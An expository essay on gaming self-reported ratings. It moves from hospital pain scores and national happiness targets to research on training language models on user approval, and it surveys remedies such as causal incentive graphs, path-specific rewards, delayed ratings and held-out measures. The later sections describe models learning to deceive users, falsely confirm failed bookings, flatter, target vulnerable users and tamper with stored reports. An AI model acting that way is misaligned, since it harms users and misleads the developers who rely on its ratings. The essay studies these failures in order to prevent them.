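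Studies of prescribing, however, suggest that hospitals do not get better pain scores by prescribing more opioids. ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, describes a study of more than 31,000 surgical patients at 47 hospitals in one state. AJMC's *HCAHPS pain scores not associated with opioid prescribing after surgery* reports that the average share of patients whose pain was "always" well controlled was 69.5 per cent in the fifth of hospitals that prescribed least and 69.1 per cent in the fifth that prescribed most. Adjusting for patients' other illnesses and earlier opioid use did not change the conclusion.

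In *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021) compared patients who had keyhole hip surgery at a New York hospital before (88 patients) and after (25 patients) it introduced a policy to reduce opioid prescribing. Prescriptions fell and satisfaction did not change significantly. Because the hospital deliberately changed prescribing, this is closer to an experiment than the comparison of 47 hospitals, but 25 patients are too few to rule out a moderate drop in satisfaction.

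These findings are consistent with doctors having felt under pressure, since a doctor who believes that opioids raise scores may prescribe more of them even if the belief is false. The large study also used insurance and pharmacy claims, whereas the survey covered pain during the hospital stay, which pills collected after discharge could not have relieved. The evidence is therefore good that more generous prescribing after surgery did not raise scores, but weak on whether the survey led doctors to prescribe more.

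The American Hospital Association's *HHS proposes hospital VBP change* (2016) reported that in July 2016 the government proposed to stop using answers to the pain questions to set hospital payments, starting in the 2018 financial year, while continuing to collect and publish them. When the government confirmed the decision that November, it said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions affected prescribing, but that it wanted to remove any financial pressure clinicians might feel.

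CMS then changed the questions. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, the new versions asked patients who had been in pain how often staff talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it. Giving more opioids does not improve a hospital's score on these questions, but neither does relieving pain, and a hospital could score well by discussing pain often and leaving it untreated. The CMS page *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* lists nine survey measures that will count towards payment in the 2030 financial year, and none of them is about pain.

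Even if the survey did encourage opioid prescribing, this would differ from flattering someone before asking for a rating, because a patient who reports that their pain has gone is telling the truth. Every common theory of wellbeing also gives some weight to relief that the patient wants. The harm would come later, through addiction, like the groggy morning after the sedative. An opioid may also be the right treatment for severe pain after an operation, so better pain scores could come with real improvement for some patients and lasting damage to others.

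### Governments with a happiness target

A government can change the survey used to judge its hospitals. A government that judged itself by its citizens' happiness would also have some control over the survey used to measure it. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who helped found the economics of happiness, used this point in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007) to argue against making national happiness an official target.

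They argue that surveys work at present because little depends on the answers, so neither governments nor respondents have much reason to distort them. Once a government's reputation depends on the national average, it has a reason to raise that average by any available means, as governments have done with economic statistics. Citizens also gain a reason to answer strategically. Someone who wants more spending on their region might claim to be miserable, and a loyal supporter of the ruling party might claim to be delighted. Frey and Stutzer proposed using happiness research to inform public debate and improve political institutions, while leaving the choice of goals to the democratic process.

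Gallup's experiment suggests that a government could raise reported wellbeing substantially just by moving political questions to the end of the survey. It could also change who answers. Many household surveys leave out prisoners, people in care homes and people who are homeless, and removing another unhappy group would raise the average without making anyone happier.

Several things make it harder in practice for a government to distort its wellbeing figures. In many countries an independent statistics office writes and publishes the questionnaire, so outsiders can notice a change in the order of the questions. Gallup's international polls provide a second figure for comparison. Governments that consult wellbeing data when they set budgets also use many other indicators, which weakens the reason to distort any one of them. Frey and Stutzer's prediction about incentives applies most strongly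 to a government that has one headline number and controls the office that produces it.

The clearest documented cases involve statistics other than wellbeing indicators. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced senior staff at the national statistics institute, and for years afterwards the official inflation rate was less than half of most private estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its figures in 2013. This was metric manipulation, like changing a stored 4 to a 7, because the published rate did not change the prices Argentines paid.

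A smaller case involved reported satisfaction. In 2008 a recording emerged of staff at Kingston University in London urging psychology students to give high marks in the National Student Survey, which feeds into university league tables. They warned that a poor result would make the students' degrees less valuable to employers. The body that funded English universities removed the department from that year's results. The university and the students both stood to gain from false answers, the combination that Frey and Stutzer feared. Neither case concerned a national happiness rating, so they support the argument only by analogy.

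Targets based on self-reports may also do good. England's public health service offers talking therapy for anxiety and depression under a programme that began in 2008. Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and a similar questionnaire about anxiety at almost every session. The programme aims for at least half of those who finish treatment to move from above the clinical thresholds to below them, and the national figure reached about 50 per cent in 2017. Controlled trials have found that the programme's main therapies work, so many of these patients probably got better because of their treatment.

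The effect of the target itself is harder to judge, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some would have improved anyway. The recovery rate also leaves out patients who attend only once, so a service could raise it by losing its most difficult patients after one appointment. To measure the target's effect, researchers would need to compare services that had it with similar services that did not, as the Medicare study did with hospitals, and follow patients long enough to see whether they stayed well.

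## Training AI systems on ratings: experiments and remedies

Companies often change several things at once when they update a live service, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, so nobody can be sure afterwards which change mattered. Researchers who run their own training experiments can choose the reward, hold everything else fixed and see what a system learns.

### An agent that presses the barometer

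In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) tested whether such a program would try to change the weather by pushing up a barometer's needle.

The program controls a simulated dog in Scotland that wants a walk. The dog can see the present weather and a barometer, but not the air pressure, which affects the weather during the walk. At each step it can go out with a coat, go out without one, wait, or press a button that sets the barometer to "high". Going out without a coat earns 8 points in sunshine and loses 8 in rain. Going out with a coat earns 4 points in rain and loses 8 in sunshine. Waiting or pressing the button loses 1 point.

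In Ashton's first experiment, pressure is equally likely to be high or low at each step, the barometer is right 90 per cent of the time, and high pressure brings sunshine 90 per cent of the time. If the barometer reads "high" by itself, the chance of sunshine is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a walk without a coat earns 5.12 points on average. If the dog has pressed the button, the chance of sunshine is still 0.5, and the same walk earns nothing on average. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading.

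Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each. DQN learned in all ten runs to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, while A2C learned in all ten to wait. The dogs trained with DQN earned about 2 points per walk, and those trained with A2C earned about 4. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy every time, so the task was not too hard for it. In a second experiment, pressure tended to persist from one step to the next, which made the present weather a useful clue, but DQN still learned to press the button in every run.

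Ashton's explanation is that DQN learns from a store of past experiences that doesn't record whether the dog has just pressed the button, so good walks after genuine high readings are mixed with disappointing walks after false ones. A2C learns only from experiences produced by its current strategy. This is a hypothesis that Ashton did not test separately.

The dog's reward depended on the weather, so pressing the button was a mistake, and a more suitable algorithm avoided it. But an assistant trained on ratings is rewarded for the indicator itself, as if the dog were rewarded for the barometer reading. Manipulating the ratings is then its best strategy, and a better algorithm would find that strategy sooner.

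### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration with a language model. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by another language model, who gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues then trained the model to produce more of what had earned approval. They used four settings:

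- Therapy-style conversations, in which users wanted to do something harmful and approved of encouragement.
- Bookings, in which a booking tool failed but users could not see the failure.
- Advice, in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated later replies more highly.
- Political questions, in which users approved of agreement.

Within a few rounds, the Llama model learned to encourage harmful plans, tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out risks and agree with even extreme opinions. Falsely reporting a successful booking improves the user's opinion of the assistant by making them believe that things went well, but their circumstances remain as bad as before. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the Llama model's size, learned similar behaviour.

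Few real people would approve of encouragement to harm themselves, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a minority of "gameable" users, whose approval the model could win by harmful means. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to give them such encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified these users from background details, and the result held even when those details did not describe anyone as gullible.

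A model can get more approval by targeting particular users than by treating everyone the same. Suppose that 2 per cent of users approve only of encouragement and 98 per cent approve only of sensible advice. A model that encourages everyone gets 2 per cent of the available approval, and one that gives everyone sensible advice gets 98 per cent. To get all of it, a model has to encourage the first group and give the second sensible advice.

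The experiment shows what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users approve of harm. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in the advice setting is unrealistic. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable. The simulation also leaves out any regret a user might feel a week later.

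Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Each safeguard helped in some settings, but neither was reliable, and in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

### Training on real reactions

Meta has since trained models on the reactions of real users. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can leave a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive hearts. Before it was used for training, they tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been optimised for hearts. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts that users gave.

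Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger Llama model. All three earned reward for helpfulness and safety, and two also earned reward for predicted hearts. The researchers assigned users to the versions at random and gave each version at least a million prompts. The helpfulness figures in the table come from a separate reward model, not from users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
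|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (comparison) | 0.72% | (comparison) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The goodbyes are a clear case of causal Goodhart. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. The pleasant conversation probably led to both the goodbye and the heart, but the reward model had learned only the correlation. The models trained on its scores began to close conversations early, and their replies contained about half as many follow-up questions. In one case, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts produced a goodbye turn after turn in response to a user who was typing gibberish.

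The goodbyes probably do not account for most of the extra hearts. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, and that the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The increase was small in absolute terms, at about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The extra hearts may have reflected better conversations or only more charming ones, and the trial did not measure wellbeing.

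Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation makes an unprompted heart informative, but it doesn't show that prompting someone to give a heart will bring them back, or that coming back is good for them.

Other recent studies suggest that the problem does not depend on gullible users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that misalignment can emerge when language models compete for an audience. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly updates a model on feedback from simulated users who give brief encouragement and accept refusals without objection. It argues that even benign training of this kind can gradually make a model misaligned. If so, removing easily manipulated users from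 the training data would not be enough to prevent misalignment.

### Finding control incentives on a graph

A developer would prefer to find such problems before training. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a test for control incentives that needs only a causal graph. The developer draws the system's decision, its reward and the variables in between, and then looks for a path of this form:

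decision → variable → reward

The system can have a control incentive over the variable only if there is such a path, whatever the strength of the links. If the path exists, the incentive will exist for at least some strengths of the links.

The formal definition compares two cases. In the first, the system follows an optimal policy. In the second, it makes the same decision, but the variable takes the value it would have had under a different decision *d*. The system has a control incentive if this substitution changes its expected reward under every optimal policy. Roughly, if the system could choose its influence on the variable separately from everything else it does, that choice would affect its reward.

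Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to influence those opinions. Their remedy is to reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then bring no reward, as long as the prediction doesn't include the effect of earlier posts.

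For an assistant that earns reward from a wellbeing report, the main path is

messages → circumstances → wellbeing → mood and judgement → report → reward

There are also two short cuts. The messages can affect mood and judgement directly, and the assistant can change the stored report directly if it can write to the file. Denying it access to the file removes the second short cut.

Even if the developer could remove both, the test would still show a control incentive over mood. Helping the user mend a friendship improves their mood, which improves their report, so mood also lies on the path the developer wants. The test also shows a control incentive over wellbeing, which is the one the developer hopes for. The developer therefore can't treat the test's results as a list of incentives to eliminate.

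Everitt and colleagues point out that the graph does not show how strong each incentive is, and that the developer must first know the causal relations. In the earlier worked example, the agent switched from flattery to help when bias carried a larger penalty, although the graph was the same.

### Rewarding only some of the paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding a system only for effects that travel along paths the designer has chosen. The designer first marks a part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. During training, the designer calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so the system earns no reward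 by changing it.

In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An agent with an ordinary reward pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific reward, the designer scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short path and has no reason to rescue them.

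An AI system can still influence users after training removes its incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues also trained simulated recommenders while treating users' preferences as delicate. Preferences still drifted, though more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, which requires that the delicate part be unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it. Mood may not meet this condition, since almost anything an assistant writes to a distressed person will affect how they feel.

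A wellbeing report raises a further difficulty because real help also changes mood. The user who has fallen out with a friend, for example, rates each day a 4. Suppose that helping the two make up would raise the rating by 3 points, 2 through the friendship and 1 through the assistant's warm tone, and that flattery alone would also raise it by 3. The table shows what each action would earn under three reward rules.

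| Reward rule | Help with the friendship | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole change in the report | 3 | 3 |
| Hold mood and judgement at their default level | 0 | 0 |
| Exclude only the direct effect of messages on mood and judgement | 2 | 0 |

The middle rule removes the reward for flattery, but also the reward for help, because the friendship affects the report only through mood and judgement. The last rule gives the result the developer wants. The definition that Farquhar and colleagues use allows this rule, because a designer can exclude one arrow and keep the rest.

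But to apply that rule, the developer has to know that help contributed 2 points through the friendship and 1 through the tone. The user's answer is 7 whichever way those points arose. A randomised trial could compare help in a warm tone with the same help in a neutral tone. If the reports rose by an average of 3 points with the warm tone and 2 with the neutral tone, the developer could attribute 1 point to the tone.

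This no longer works if warmth also gives the user the courage to write to the friend. The improved mood then affects the report in two ways. It may linger until the user answers, and it may lead to the letter and the reconciliation, which is the only effect the developer wants to reward. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects over more than one time step, because the same variable can be part of both a path that should be rewarded and one that shouldn't. A designer can calculate the effects in a simulation, but simulating a real user would require assumptions about that person that might be wrong.

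Which causal paths to reward also depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist would reward direct improvements in mood and exclude only changes in how people use the scale. A therapist who helps a perfectionist accept ordinary work changes the patient's standards rather than their circumstances, and many people would want to reward that too.

A developer could judge the messages instead of tracing their effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. It measures separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Penalising the tactics would discourage obvious manipulation without penalising the model every time a user is in a good mood. But it would miss subtler manipulation, which the models that Williams and colleagues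 used as judges often failed to recognise.

A developer could also ask the assistant to explain how a message would raise the rating, which might expose a crude plan such as editing the file. But when Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its private reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

### Asking again later

Flattery and false reassurance work best on someone who gives a rating straight away. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of delaying the rating in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see every product's features and price, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's benefit was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought something that failed their main requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid.

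When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after each conversation, simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their actual benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim falsely that a television had 8K resolution. In another version of the training, the evaluator found out how the purchase turned out before rating the conversation.

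Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They calculated regret from whether buyers chose to return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
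| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one was much worse for its customers. Delaying the ratings removed most of the reward for false claims, because customers would notice that they had the wrong television whatever the chatbot had told them.

Shopping is a favourable case, however, because the outcome is easy to check and Liang and colleagues could simulate it immediately. They argue that errors in the simulation do little harm because the chatbot cannot influence those errors through what it tells the customer. But a chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulation overrates. Simulating whether two friends will make up is also much harder than simulating whether a television has a certain feature.

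*Position* proposes asking real users instead, through opt-in surveys days or weeks later. Developers would first use these surveys to evaluate a model, and would train on them only after validating them. The surveys could include established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and questions about the specific decision a user had sought advice on. The proposal is still untested.

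Delaying the survey keeps an assistant from raising its ratings through passing moods, false beliefs that events soon correct, or persuasion that wears off. Delay helps less against a lowered standard, a false belief that nothing contradicts, or daily flattery. An assistant that knows the survey date can also flatter the user that morning, so someone else should choose the date at random.

Late answers are also sparse and noisy. A user may exchange 500 messages with an assistant before the survey arrives, and a single answer can't show which messages helped. *Position* suggests training another model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, which would provide a signal at every turn. But that prediction would be a new indicator, and an assistant trained on it might learn to produce conversations that only look as if they will end well. *Position* also acknowledges the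 privacy risk and asks developers to collect as little data as possible. People who opt in may differ from those who don't, and an assistant's score would rise if its unhappiest users stopped answering.

### Several indicators

A developer could combine several indicators so that gaming one of them raises the reward less. How well this works depends on whether the same action can bias all of them. The agent in the earlier example has 10 units of resources, enough to improve a person's circumstances by 1 point or to bias a report by 10 points. If the developer rewards the average of two reports, each with its own source of bias, better circumstances raise both reports, and therefore the average, by 1 point. Spending everything on biasing one report raises the average by 5 points, so the agent would still choose bias. The developer would need more than ten such reports before improving circumstances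 became the better choice. If all the reports depended on mood, adding more would not help, because one compliment would raise them all.

Rewarding the smaller of two improvements works better if at least one indicator is hard to bias. Suppose the second indicator is a friend's account of how the user is doing, and biasing it takes 30 units per point. Biasing both indicators upward by a point would then take 31 units, so an agent with 10 units would earn only about 0.3 points that way, compared with a full point for improving the user's circumstances.

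Meta's experiment shows the weakness of adding signals together. The models earned reward for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and a gain in hearts could make up for a loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should discourage models from saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation. This keeps a model from earning more reward by raising one signal at the expense of another. However, it still rewards actions that raise all the signals without helping, and it may fail to reward real help that one of the indicators doesn't register.

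### A measure kept out of training

A developer can also leave a measure out of the reward and use it only to check the result. Because that measure has no path to the reward, the assistant has no control incentive over it. The medical researchers used such a measure when they counted deaths as well as irregular heartbeats. Liang and colleagues calculated how much customers benefited, which exposed the chatbot that earned good ratings with false claims.

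The check does not by itself stop the assistant from gaming the rating it is trained on, and it works only if it covers the people who are harmed. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often did not change. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The tests contained nothing that resembled those users, so they did not trigger the behaviour the model had learned.

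A survey of real users could miss the same harm if the developer looks only at the average. Suppose training raises wellbeing by 0.1 points for 98 per cent of users and lowers it by 3 points for the rest. The average rises by about 0.04 points, so the update looks like a small improvement. To detect the harm, the developer would have to survey enough people who are lonely, ill or unusually dependent on the assistant, and analyse their results separately.

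The measure also loses its independence if developers use it to choose between models. A company that trains 50 versions and releases the one with the best result is selecting partly for error in the measure. If the result depends on mood, the company is also selecting for flattery, even though no version was trained on the measure. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping another measure for a final check and using it rarely.

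### Questions about circumstances

A developer could ask the user whether they have spoken to their friend this week, instead of how happy they are. A compliment from the AI is unlikely to change the answer, and someone who has come to expect less of friendship still knows whether a conversation took place. Such questions therefore prevent most of the ways an AI could improve the answers by changing the user's mood or judgement.

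The answers can still be wrong. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people seem to have reported their own AI use inaccurately. An assistant with access to the user's calendar or messages could check such reports, but the user would lose some privacy and the assistant might be able to alter those records too.

Asking users about their circumstances also doesn't prevent the failures of upstream indicators. An assistant rewarded for contact between friends might arrange a daily call that both of them dread, or urge a user to return to someone who treats them badly. It would have no incentive to help with a bereavement that the questions didn't cover. A developer could reduce these problems by asking users what they want to change before the assistant starts advising them, and later asking whether it has changed. The assistant would then gain nothing by persuading them to want something easier.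 But users may sensibly change their minds, so they would need a way to revise the goal, and a persuasive assistant could influence the revision.
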